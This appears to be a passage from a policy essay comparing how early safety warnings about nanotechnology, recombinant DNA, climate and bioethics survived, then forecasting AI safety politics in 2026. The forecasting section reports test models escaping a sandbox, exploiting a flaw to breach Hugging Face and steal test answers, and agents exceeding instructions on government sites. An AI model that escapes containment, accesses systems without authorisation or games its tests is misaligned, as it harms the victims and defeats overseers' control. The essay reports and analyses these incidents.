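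The second explanation is that assemblers may be impossible. Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In 1999 he told Congress that Drexler's idea would "always remain a fantasy". He argued that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to work in such a small space, and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed the design Smalley was attacking, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build things. In their last exchange, published in *Chemical and Engineering News* in December 2003, they largely failed to address each other's arguments, and Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of having "scared our children".

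Drexler's example from biology shows that some molecular machines are possible, but not necessarily the ones he proposed. The physicist Richard Jones, commenting on the later New Atlantis article, pointed out that machines in cells work on different principles from scaled-down factories because physics is so different in water at that size.

Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, adds a third explanation, that the advocates antagonised the scientists they most needed. Muehlhauser was studying field growth for Open Philanthropy, partly to learn how to build research on AI risk. He found that the advocates of molecular nanotechnology sought a popular audience before doing much technical work, and were dismissive of neighbouring fields such as chemistry. Drexler's bestseller came out six years before his technical textbook, and in 2001 he wrote that many researchers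 whose work seemed relevant were "actually the wrong experts". Chemists resented the publicity, which some wrongly suspected had earned the advocates a lot of money, and responded by keeping the advocates out. Muehlhauser calls these rough impressions, and says that doubts about feasibility might entirely explain the field's slow growth.

Drexler's account best explains what happened in Congress in 2003. People who were sure that assemblers were impossible should have welcomed a study that would confirm it, unless they feared that an official study would make the idea look respectable. His account also explains why a field broad enough to include photography excluded the idea that had made it famous. But it can't explain the years from 1986 to 2000, when there was no large programme to protect and molecular nanotechnology still attracted very little money.

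Doubts about feasibility better explain both those years and what happened abroad. Jones estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research was American, and thought the quarrel hardly mattered in countries such as China, Korea and Japan. No laboratory there built an assembler either. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* also doubted that politics was the main obstacle. The physicist Philip Moriarty had obtained funding for relevant experiments in Britain, while some of the idea's leading supporters kept publishing calculations.

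Muehlhauser's explanation accounts for the bitterness of the dispute, and perhaps for why few chemists were willing to test the idea. The three explanations are compatible, and the most likely combination is that industry removed the study for the reasons Drexler gave, but that his programme would have struggled even if the study had gone ahead.

Talk of grey goo declined partly because Drexler, who had started it, gave up part of his warning. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing didn't need self-replicating machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that fear of such machines had hampered rational debate and diverted attention from serious issues such as competition between countries.

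### The danger that got funded

Government safety money went to a narrower question, whether very small particles are poisonous. Nanoparticles can enter the body, and a material that is harmless in larger pieces may behave differently at that size. *A Matter of Size* describes two studies in which researchers put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of mice and rats. Both found toxic effects that differed from those of ordinary carbon dust.

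The initiative planned to spend $38.5 million on health, safety and environmental research in 2006, about 3.5% of the $1.1 billion that agencies had reported for 2005. Environmental Defense, a campaign group, wanted $100 million a year, or about 10% of the budget, for at least seven years. The National Research Council's committee also called for more such research because the results so far were inconclusive.

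This was a reasonable use of the money, since companies were already selling products with nanoparticles in them and factory workers might be breathing the particles in. Toxicologists could test the particles on animals, and existing agencies had powers over chemicals and workplaces. But Drexler had warned about a different danger, self-replicating machines. The Act had told the committee to consider them, yet the committee's review of responsible development concentrated on health and the environment. From Drexler's point of view, "safety" had been diluted to mean the problems of products on sale. A toxicologist could reply that Drexler had no special claim to the word. The American AI testing centre's focus on "demonstrable risks" shows the same preference for dangers that officials can already measure.

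### How far AI resembles nanotechnology

Nanotechnology and AI safety both began with a few people outside the scientific mainstream who described an extremely powerful technology, relied largely on philanthropists and reached the public through a bestseller. Their arguments were theoretical, because there was nothing to test. When large sums of money arrived, the name of the field came to cover much more than these people had meant by it, and companies with ordinary products did not want to be associated with catastrophe.

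The biggest difference is that developers later built much of what the AI safety circle had warned about. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the circle's most extreme predictions remain untested. But general-purpose systems that plan, deceive and act on their own now exist, and researchers can experiment on them. The National Research Council had asked for experiments that could connect Drexler's theory to reality. AI researchers have many experiments of that kind, along with evidence from the loss-of-control incidents of 2026.

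Sunscreen manufacturers had no plans to build an assembler, so they lost nothing by dismissing Drexler. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, are trying to build the systems that worried early AI safety advocates, and their customers want those systems to follow instructions, so neither company can treat the whole subject as science fiction.

AI safety advocates also won over more of the scientists in neighbouring fields, including Yoshua Bengio. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was the work of other machine-learning researchers they had won over. Drexler never had comparable allies among leading chemists.

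The harm from displacing early warnings also differs between the two fields. If assemblers are impossible, the world lost very little when officials ignored Drexler's warnings, and the money for toxicology probably did more good than research on grey goo would have done. Neglecting the control of AI becomes more dangerous as the systems improve. No assembler has ever existed, so none could fail and revive Drexler's warnings, but failures of real AI systems can revive neglected ones, as they did in Washington in 2026.

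## When have early safety concerns survived?

Warnings about genetic engineering, climate change and new medical treatments led to institutions that have lasted for decades. But the people who gave the warnings lost something each time, usually control over which questions those institutions studied.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In June 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Berg postponed the experiment.

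By 1973 a new enzyme had made gene splicing much easier, and scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers. The academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues called on scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to other viruses or to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can exchange.

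Scientists observed the 1974 moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments, even though no law backed it and nobody had shown that the experiments were harmful. AI labs didn't pause when people signed an open letter in March 2023 asking them to. One likely reason for the difference is that Paul Berg's group, which called for the 1974 moratorium, wanted to halt its own work, while most people who signed the 2023 letter didn't run the labs they hoped to stop.

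In February 1975, 153 people, including 16 journalists and four lawyers, met at Asilomar to discuss how recombinant DNA research could resume. As Peterson (2010) explains in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, the organisers limited the discussion to laboratory hazards, leaving out biological weapons and whether anyone should do such research at all. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent an open letter doubting that molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone". The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

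The participants nearly failed to agree even on laboratory hazards. Berg recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it. People doing the safest work would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench, while the most dangerous work would require airlocks, showers, and equipment to filter or burn the outgoing air. The British biologist Sydney Brenner argued for a second barrier, breeding weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Lawyers then warned the scientists that they could face lawsuits and government regulation, which made the scientists more determined to end the meeting with rules of their own. On the last morning almost everyone voted for the organisers' statement. The four or five opponents included James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the call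 for a moratorium seven months earlier.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the statement into guidelines in June 1976. NIH could not make law, so its rules bound only its own staff and the scientists it paid. It also had an interest in promoting the research it funded. At a public hearing that year, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss pointed out that scientists who advised on the rules might seem to have a stake in them, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts. But control of grants gave NIH leverage. When Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients without permission in 1980, NIH penalised his existing grants and made new ones harder for him to get.

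Several members of Congress proposed bills to regulate the research, but none passed. Peterson attributes this partly to disagreements in Congress and partly to lobbying by scientists who wanted NIH to stay in charge. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* says that Watson had come to regret supporting the moratorium and campaigned against any legislation. In 1977 Berg wrote to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. Some cities acted on their own. Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a citizens' review board, held hearings and passed a safety ordinance. In OODA Loop's *beneath the biotech boom*, the historian Robin Scheffler says that Asilomar did not settle the safety question and that standards for industry came later, first in Cambridge.

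NIH first cut the rules substantially at the end of 1978 and relaxed them quickly in the early 1980s. By about 1982 only a few controls remained, and local institutions ran them. Some of Asilomar's organisers were by then asking NIH to make the remaining rules voluntary and abolish the committee that oversaw them.

### Profit or evidence?

The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that commercial interest displaced the debate over the hazards of genetic engineering. She describes how genetic engineering entered business between 1976 and 1979 and set off a "cloning gold rush" over the next three years, while NIH dismantled its controls. Wright treats biomedical research as an industry with its own interest in avoiding regulation, and risk assessment as partly political.

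The opposing view is that NIH relaxed the rules because the research turned out to be safe. LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH oversight committee, argues this in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir of running NIH during the controversy. Walters accepts that recombinant DNA posed no unique dangers, but thinks scientists couldn't have known this in 1975 and were right to be careful. He estimates the caution delayed research by two or three years at most. Experiments resumed in 1976, and Peterson records no escapes from laboratories.

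The dates can't settle this dispute, because the reassuring evidence and the investors arrived at about the same time. Walters notes that several industrialised countries relaxed their rules roughly in parallel, which would be expected whether they were responding to the same evidence or competing for a new industry. Watson was already calling for an end to the moratorium in February 1975, before there was much of an industry, which counts against a purely commercial explanation. Scientists could oppose the rules simply because they wanted to get on with their experiments.

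The evidence was also better on some hazards than on others. A 1977 conference at Falmouth concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut infection. That conclusion did not address all eleven of the worries that Peterson lists from scientists' discussions, which included new plant diseases and the spread of antibiotic resistance. No laboratory test could settle wider questions such as the genetic engineering of humans, which people were already arguing about widely in the early 1970s, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*.

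Walters is probably right about the laboratory rules, since so much research has followed without the disasters people feared. Wright's account better explains why the United States never passed a law, and why a debate over who should control a powerful technology narrowed to laboratory safety. The scientists had narrowed it themselves at Asilomar, before most of the money arrived, and the narrower version was the one they could agree on.

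### The climate panel

In October 1985 an international group of scientists met in Villach, Austria. They concluded that the first half of the 21st century would bring a larger rise in global temperature than any in human history. They attended as individuals, not as government representatives. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the United Nations Environment Programme, had just helped negotiate a convention on the ozone layer and wanted one on the climate. In 1986 his agency, the World Meteorological Organization and an international council of scientific bodies each chose two experts to form the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases.

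This six-member group had serious weaknesses, according to *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997). It had no budget and no duty to report to governments, and one observer compared its members to private consultants. A foundation paid for two workshops in 1987, where participants proposed that policymakers limit warming to 0.1°C a decade. In 1988, participants at a conference in Toronto called on governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005.

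Governments had already begun to replace the group. The World Meteorological Organization's executive council asked for an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate science in mid-1987, a few months before the first workshop. Agrawala concludes that the workshops and the Toronto conference can't have caused that decision, although other accounts say they did. The idea came mainly from Washington, where officials who disagreed about almost everything else each had a reason to like it:

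- The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. Agrawala suspects some resentment too, because the department had been competing with the Villach organisers for the same scientists.
- The White House thought the evidence was too weak to justify expensive policies, and more study would buy time.
- The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a treaty, and a process that involved many governments made one more likely.

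American officials also did not want Tolba to dominate climate policy as he had dominated ozone policy. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a book on the panel, adds that the United States probably wanted more control over any decision to limit emissions.

The resulting Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) first met in November 1988. Scientists write its long reports, and other experts and governments review them. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line and must all agree on the wording. Oil exporters push for more emphasis on uncertainty, and small island states for more emphasis on danger. A British diplomat described a session in 1990 that ended at four in the morning with delegates shouting at each other from the front of the hall.

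This procedure gave the panel an authority that six experts could not have had. The number of participating countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich nations, rose from 14 in 1988 to 98 in 1995. Bert Bolin, the panel's first chairman, had argued that developing countries would not trust an assessment unless their own scientists and officials had helped produce it. Jean Ripert, the diplomat who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, told Agrawala that governments would "definitely not" have signed it without the panel.

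In return, the panel gave up some of its independence. It avoids recommending policies, and its summaries are vaguer than the statements from Villach and Toronto. The United States chaired the working group on possible responses in the first two years, and reportedly used that position to show that there was no urgent need for more action.

But Agrawala doesn't think the earlier groups were better. The scientific basis for a single safe rate of warming was weak, and scientists have no special authority to decide how much warming is tolerable, because that is a value judgement. Governments have also used their power over the text to correct faults. In 1995 they refused to approve a report that valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in poor ones.

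The panel's authority did not extend to energy policy. In 1997 there was still no binding agreement to cut emissions. Agrawala blamed this mainly on the American fossil fuel lobby and on governments that were not fully committed to an agreement. The convention and the panel had kept climate change on official agendas, but they hadn't made it less expensive to cut emissions.

The *International AI Safety Report* is AI's counterpart to the IPCC's climate assessments, but its writers are independent and governments don't approve its wording. It can therefore be blunter about loss of control than an IPCC-style summary, but governments also find it easier to ignore, as they did in the Delhi declaration.

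### Bioethics

For most of the twentieth century, American doctors decided what was ethical in medicine. From the 1960s, new techniques such as heart transplants raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on. So did scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. As Muehlhauser recounts, theologians and philosophers began working on these questions full-time and came to call themselves bioethicists.

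Muehlhauser relies heavily on the historian Robert Baker, who thinks American bioethicists succeeded because doctors had left a gap. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association let each doctor interpret its ethical principles individually, so it had little to offer when judges and officials needed answers. Europe had the same new technology, but its medical associations had kept their authority. The Dutch association, for example, negotiated rules on euthanasia directly with the legal authorities, with no major role for bioethicists. This comparison makes Baker's explanation more convincing than one based on new technology alone.

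Philanthropists paid for much of the early work in medical ethics. The Rockefeller Foundation helped fund the Hastings Center, founded in 1969, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University in 1971. Muehlhauser estimates that $10 million to $20 million, spent from the late 1960s through the 1970s, probably played a major part in transforming the field. In his view, the funders did the obvious things, such as paying for research centres and workshops, and were lucky that so much came of it. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without them, but isn't sure.

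The money bought expertise that was ready when institutions needed it. In 1983 a survey found ethics committees in only 4.3% of hospitals with more than 200 beds. A presidential commission then published a model law for creating them, and by 1985 about 60% of hospitals had one. The two surveys may have counted somewhat different hospitals, but the change was still very fast. In 1988 the body that accredits American hospitals began to require a committee or an equivalent, and now almost all hospitals have one. Required courses in medical ethics also spread, from none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey in 1972 to 84% by 1984. Doctors had not written a suitable textbook, so students learned from one by bioethicists.

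It is harder to say what the early bioethicists lost. They tended to be more cautious than doctors about developing new medical techniques, but the institutions they inspired mostly deal with other questions. A hospital committee can advise a family and a doctor on whether to switch off a ventilator, but it has no say in whether anyone should develop the next life-prolonging machine. Many bioethicists also now judge medicine mainly by its results, as doctors traditionally did. Hospitals took in their critics, much as the Tennessee Valley Authority did in Selznick's study, but the critics also changed how doctors think and talk about their patients.

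### Five cases compared

The table compares these three cases with atomic weapons and nanotechnology. The entries are rough judgements about the years when each set of institutions took shape.

| | Atomic weapons | Nanotechnology | Recombinant DNA | Climate | Bioethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the technology | One government, then several | Nobody had an assembler; companies and laboratories controlled the rest | Mostly scientists who depended on public grants | Energy companies and everyone who burned fuel | Doctors and hospitals |
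| Military value | Decisive | Hypothetical | Possible, but fears were easing | Small | Small |
| Visible harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, later fallout | None from assemblers | None | Disputed | Research scandals |
| Cost of caution | Possible military weakness | Low for a study, but it might alarm the public | A few years' delay and better laboratories | Rebuilding the energy supply | Staff time |
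| Legal foothold | A domestic law, later treaties | One official study | Conditions on grants | UN resolutions, then a convention | Court rulings and accreditation |
| What lasted | Inspections and a partial test ban | Research on toxic particles | Laboratory safety rules | An expert panel | Committees and courses |

Early safety concerns seem to have had a much better chance of surviving when people had to give up little to address them. Biologists could follow the NIH rules and still do most of their experiments, and hospitals could set up committees without giving up any treatments. Caution about carbon or atomic bombs required far greater sacrifices. Governments accepted a climate panel and nuclear inspections, but they resisted deep cuts in emissions or arsenals. The size of the sacrifice therefore seems to affect how much an institution can change more than whether it exists.

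Safety concerns were also more likely to survive when an institution could already withhold something valuable. NIH could cut off a scientist's grants, and the accrediting body could refuse to approve a hospital. By contrast, Drexler's supporters won only a study, which ended when the reviewers published it. Leverage like NIH's weakens as private money grows. By 1995, American industry was spending $18.6 billion a year on health research, compared with the federal government's $13.4 billion. Leading AI companies don't depend on research grants, so a government that wants similar leverage has to find it elsewhere, as the US government did with export controls in June 2026.

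Biologists wrote their rules before recombinant DNA had hurt anyone, so visible harm was not essential. Who gave the warning may have mattered more. Berg and his colleagues were leaders in the field they wanted to restrain, whereas most chemists regarded Drexler as an outsider. Bioethicists were outsiders too, but they took up a subject that doctors had left to others, while Drexler entered one that chemists still worked in.

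Military value is the hardest condition to judge. Atomic weapons are the only case with decisive military value, and caution about them was also very expensive, so we can't separate the effect of military value from the effect of expense. AI resembles atomic weapons in both respects.

Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, especially with five conditions to choose from, since almost any combination would fit some of the cases. The cases are also a biased sample. Muehlhauser chose his partly because they resembled AI risk research as it stood in 2016 and partly because good sources existed. Historians seldom write at length about forgotten warnings, so failures are probably much more common than in this table.

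The cases also influenced one another. In April 1976 FAS's *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* compared transplanting genes with splitting atoms. American officials designed the climate panel with the ozone negotiations in mind. Bioethics centres were already holding workshops when the recombinant DNA controversy began. In 1982 a presidential commission on bioethics suggested adapting the NIH committee, which had nearly run out of work, to review gene therapy. The committee took on that job over the next few years, so two of the three successes partly overlap.

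## How is the place of safety in AI politics expected to change?

Most guesses about the future of safety in AI politics are versions of four forecasts. Public attention could fade, an accident could put safety back at the top of the agenda, governments could absorb safety into their own control of AI, or political parties could divide over it. Several of these could happen at once, and events in 2026 provided some evidence on each.

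### Attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs gave the classic reason to expect the public to lose interest in a problem. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. The problem exists and may already be serious. Some experts are alarmed, but most people haven't noticed.
2. A dramatic event alerts the public. People are frightened, but also confident that their leaders can solve the problem quickly if they try.
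3. People learn how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, some feel threatened by the cost, and others are bored. By then a newer issue has usually reached the second stage.
5. The problem gets little attention, although it may briefly return to the news. The agencies and programmes that governments set up earlier usually keep working.

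AI safety followed this pattern fairly closely until the end of 2025. Specialists had worried about it for two decades, and everyone else took notice after ChatGPT came out. The Bletchley summit had some of the optimism of the second stage. The argument over California's SB 1047 was largely about cost. By the time of the Paris summit, politicians had moved on to growth, but the safety institutes survived.

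If the cycle repeats, news coverage will fall even if AI systems keep causing incidents, and bills now before legislatures will lapse. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Lehane, seems to be planning for something like this. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) urged Congress in September to pass compulsory safety rules before it adjourned, because the window was open only "for now". Congress had not passed them by early December. Delay could make action less likely, since Hogwood (1985) found that governments are usually most active on an issue, for example in creating or reorganising agencies, when public concern peaks or just afterwards.

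Downs thought the cycle applied only to problems that hurt a minority, came from arrangements that benefited many people or a powerful few, and were not exciting in themselves. AI has powerful beneficiaries. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the share of the American stock market that depends on hopes for AI at roughly 40%. But AI isn't dull, and new models keep giving journalists something new to report. That may explain why safety returned so strongly in 2026, after only a year or so out of favour. The theory doesn't predict how long the revival will last. Nisbet (2006) complained that researchers had seldom specified or tested what drives these cycles.

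### An accident restores safety

Some people expected the politics of AI safety to fix itself as growing harm forced governments to act. Leicht explained this view in February 2025 with the example of nuclear power, which lost political support after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. If this view is right, new restrictions should follow soon after an AI accident and address its cause.

In July 2026, an accident occurred while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and reported it to the police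 days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to investigate, concluded that the models had been trying to get a high score rather than following a long-term plan. Amodei, Olah and colleagues had described this behaviour, called reward hacking, in 2016.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do AI research. The signatories feared that this could make AI improve faster than people could understand or control it, and said that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone.

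The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or propose a treaty, a deadline or a threshold at which slowing down should begin. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause, only the ability to have one later.

The list of signatories copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 entries on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day, the statement had more than 1,200 signatories. They were unusually senior, and included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Only a small minority of employees signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz,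 reproduces an early estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports several criticisms of the statement. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. Others suspected big companies of trying to keep smaller rivals out. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the signatories' employers, "They could just stop." Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was far too mild. He argued that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately.

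Sinofsky has a point, because Paul Berg's group had stopped its own experiments in 1974 without waiting for a government. But biologists who paused didn't expect a rival to gain decisive power in the meantime. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, a pause can make a disaster more likely if it shrinks the leader's lead. The model leaves out the main reason to pause, which is that the leader may learn more about safety.

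The companies did pause, briefly.

| Company | What went wrong | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Hugging Face breach in July, and early signs that its next model, Astra, would be an extremely capable hacker | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it meant to release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
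| OpenAI | Agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites, and a research model gained limited access to the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Late September to 1 October |

Accounts of OpenAI's last training pause differ. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing the government website incidents on 25 September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause from 20 September and attributes it to the research model's internet access.

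These pauses are evidence of an effect on decisions, which is the hardest kind to find. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that they caused long delays to research, and estimates that the company's new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

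The accidents are a better explanation for the new precautions than the July statement, which some people in the industry credited, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI began restricting its research systems immediately after the breach, before the statement came out, and many of its new safeguards address what went wrong. By November its frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*.

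However, each company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* recounts that in mid-August Anthropic argued its safeguards were good enough to continue. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the world needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, instead of ad hoc ones. The accidents changed what companies did but did not lead to a federal law in the following four months.

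### The state absorbs safety

Governments could also take AI's dangers seriously, but mainly as a reason to control the technology themselves. Bostrom had considered outright nationalisation, and the Center for American Progress already sees a milder form of state control in Washington's informal licensing of models. If this forecast is right, officials will decide who gets powerful models and keep their reasons secret, but refuse any general limit that might slow their own country down.

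The June measures, the September Accord and President Trump's remarks between the two all fit this forecast well. Condon reports that in late September, as OpenAI was pausing for the second time, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and would stay there. By then, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, found the administration and its allies almost alone in opposing ground rules, and contrasted Trump's position with that of Xi Jinping, China's president.

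The US and Chinese governments agreed in May to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Trump had just met Xi in Washington. Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences.

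A channel of this kind could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company while trying to raise its score on a test. Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could persuade them otherwise. But the agreement doesn't limit what either country builds. At best, regular contact might reduce what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. In their model, if the leader is ahead by 0.1 and enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, the leader's safety level rises only from 0.1 to 0.2, which leaves a 0.8 probability of disaster.

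China's official language on AI risk has become stronger. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, 2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). Xi had also said in Washington that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

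The *Qiushi* essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders would never discuss a joint slowdown, as American companies and officials have done for years to oppose safety rules. But the essay is not policy, and a one-party state has its own reasons to want AI that stays under control. The early advocates would have agreed with the essay about the danger, but many of them would not have wanted the Party to decide whom a controllable superintelligence should obey.

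### Parties divide over it

The last forecast is that AI safety will become a party issue, like gun control or abortion in the United States. One party would put it in its platform and pass laws when it had a majority, and the other would try to repeal them. In February 2025, Leicht thought Republicans opposed safety and Democrats neglected it, and had little hope that Democrats would make it a priority in 2026 or 2028.

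Some politicians on the left have since gone much further than the early safety agenda. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. That month Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency", according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Newsweek, December 2026).

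Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence has not become law, and Trump could veto it even though Democrats won control of Congress in November. For now its main effect may be to change which policies politicians consider reasonable. Compulsory audits look moderate beside a ban, but Republicans who might have accepted audits could come to see them as a step towards one.

The parties were still not clearly divided over AI safety at the end of 2026. Trahan and Obernolte wrote their compromise across party lines, some Republicans in the states defended safety rules against the White House, and Trump's own officials had taken models offline. Companies were divided internally too. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier", Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". In October 2025, Leicht's *The Devil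 You Know* described how safety advocates and Trump's allies in the technology industry each thought they could win without a deal. Beliefs like that could make the division clearer.

Voters' priorities will affect how much the parties invest in the issue. Polls that ask whether people favour AI regulation are a poor guide to those priorities, because someone can support safety tests and still vote entirely on the price of food. Surveys that make people rank issues are more useful. One by Blue Rose Research put AI 29th out of 39. That ranking covers AI as a whole, including jobs and data centres, so loss of control alone would probably have come lower.

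An issue that ranks low can still matter politically, because a small group of voters who care intensely about it can decide a primary, and an issue that is rising fast attracts ambitious candidates. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, the host, Jordan Schneider, observes that politicians now campaign on AI, which hardly came up in the 2024 presidential debates. Leicht replies that they don't yet know what to offer. Neither party has a settled position on loss of control, so safety advocates still have some chance of influencing both.

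### How Leicht's warnings have held up

In February 2025, Leicht warned safety advocates not to rely on a disaster to revive their cause, a warning that later events have tested. There might never be a warning accident, or the first serious accident might be a catastrophe that left no chance of a political response, because AI "could go well up until it goes really badly".

So far, AI seems to produce at least some warnings before a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach alarmed Altman but was small enough for the victim to contain, and other incidents followed. Leicht's advice was still sound, because nobody could have known in 2025 that the first famous accident would involve stolen test answers instead of a disabled hospital. Preparation also made the accident more useful. When OpenAI and Anthropic needed outside investigators, they could call on groups that philanthropists had been funding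 for years, such as Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI models.

Leicht also warned against "poisoned wins", including broad state laws. Leicht argued that these laws would do little to influence the most advanced AI, and that opponents would blame the safety movement whenever a clumsy rule drove a start-up away. The movement might even do better to distance itself from such laws.

This warning has held up less well. California and New York narrowed their laws to large developers, so opponents can point to few sympathetic victims. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now says it has supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law. In September it endorsed four more California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots, and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had changed its mind about some of them. He hopes that matching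 state laws will become a standard for Congress to adopt, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". Even the federal compromise that Leicht liked in 2026 was based on the strictest state laws.

OpenAI's support deserves some suspicion, because its president helped fund the network that attacked Alex Bores over the RAISE Act, and a company may endorse weak state laws partly to discourage stronger ones. But if the laws had discredited the safety cause, a company with OpenAI's interests would hardly want to support them publicly.

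Leicht was more accurate about the allies that safety advocates might gain. The same essay warned against quick coalitions with other opponents of AI, such as environmentalists who object to data centres. In 2026 the broad coalition defending state laws made it harder for safety groups to accept Trahan's compromise, and the obligations that came with defending the laws did more harm than the laws themselves.

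### How much time is left?

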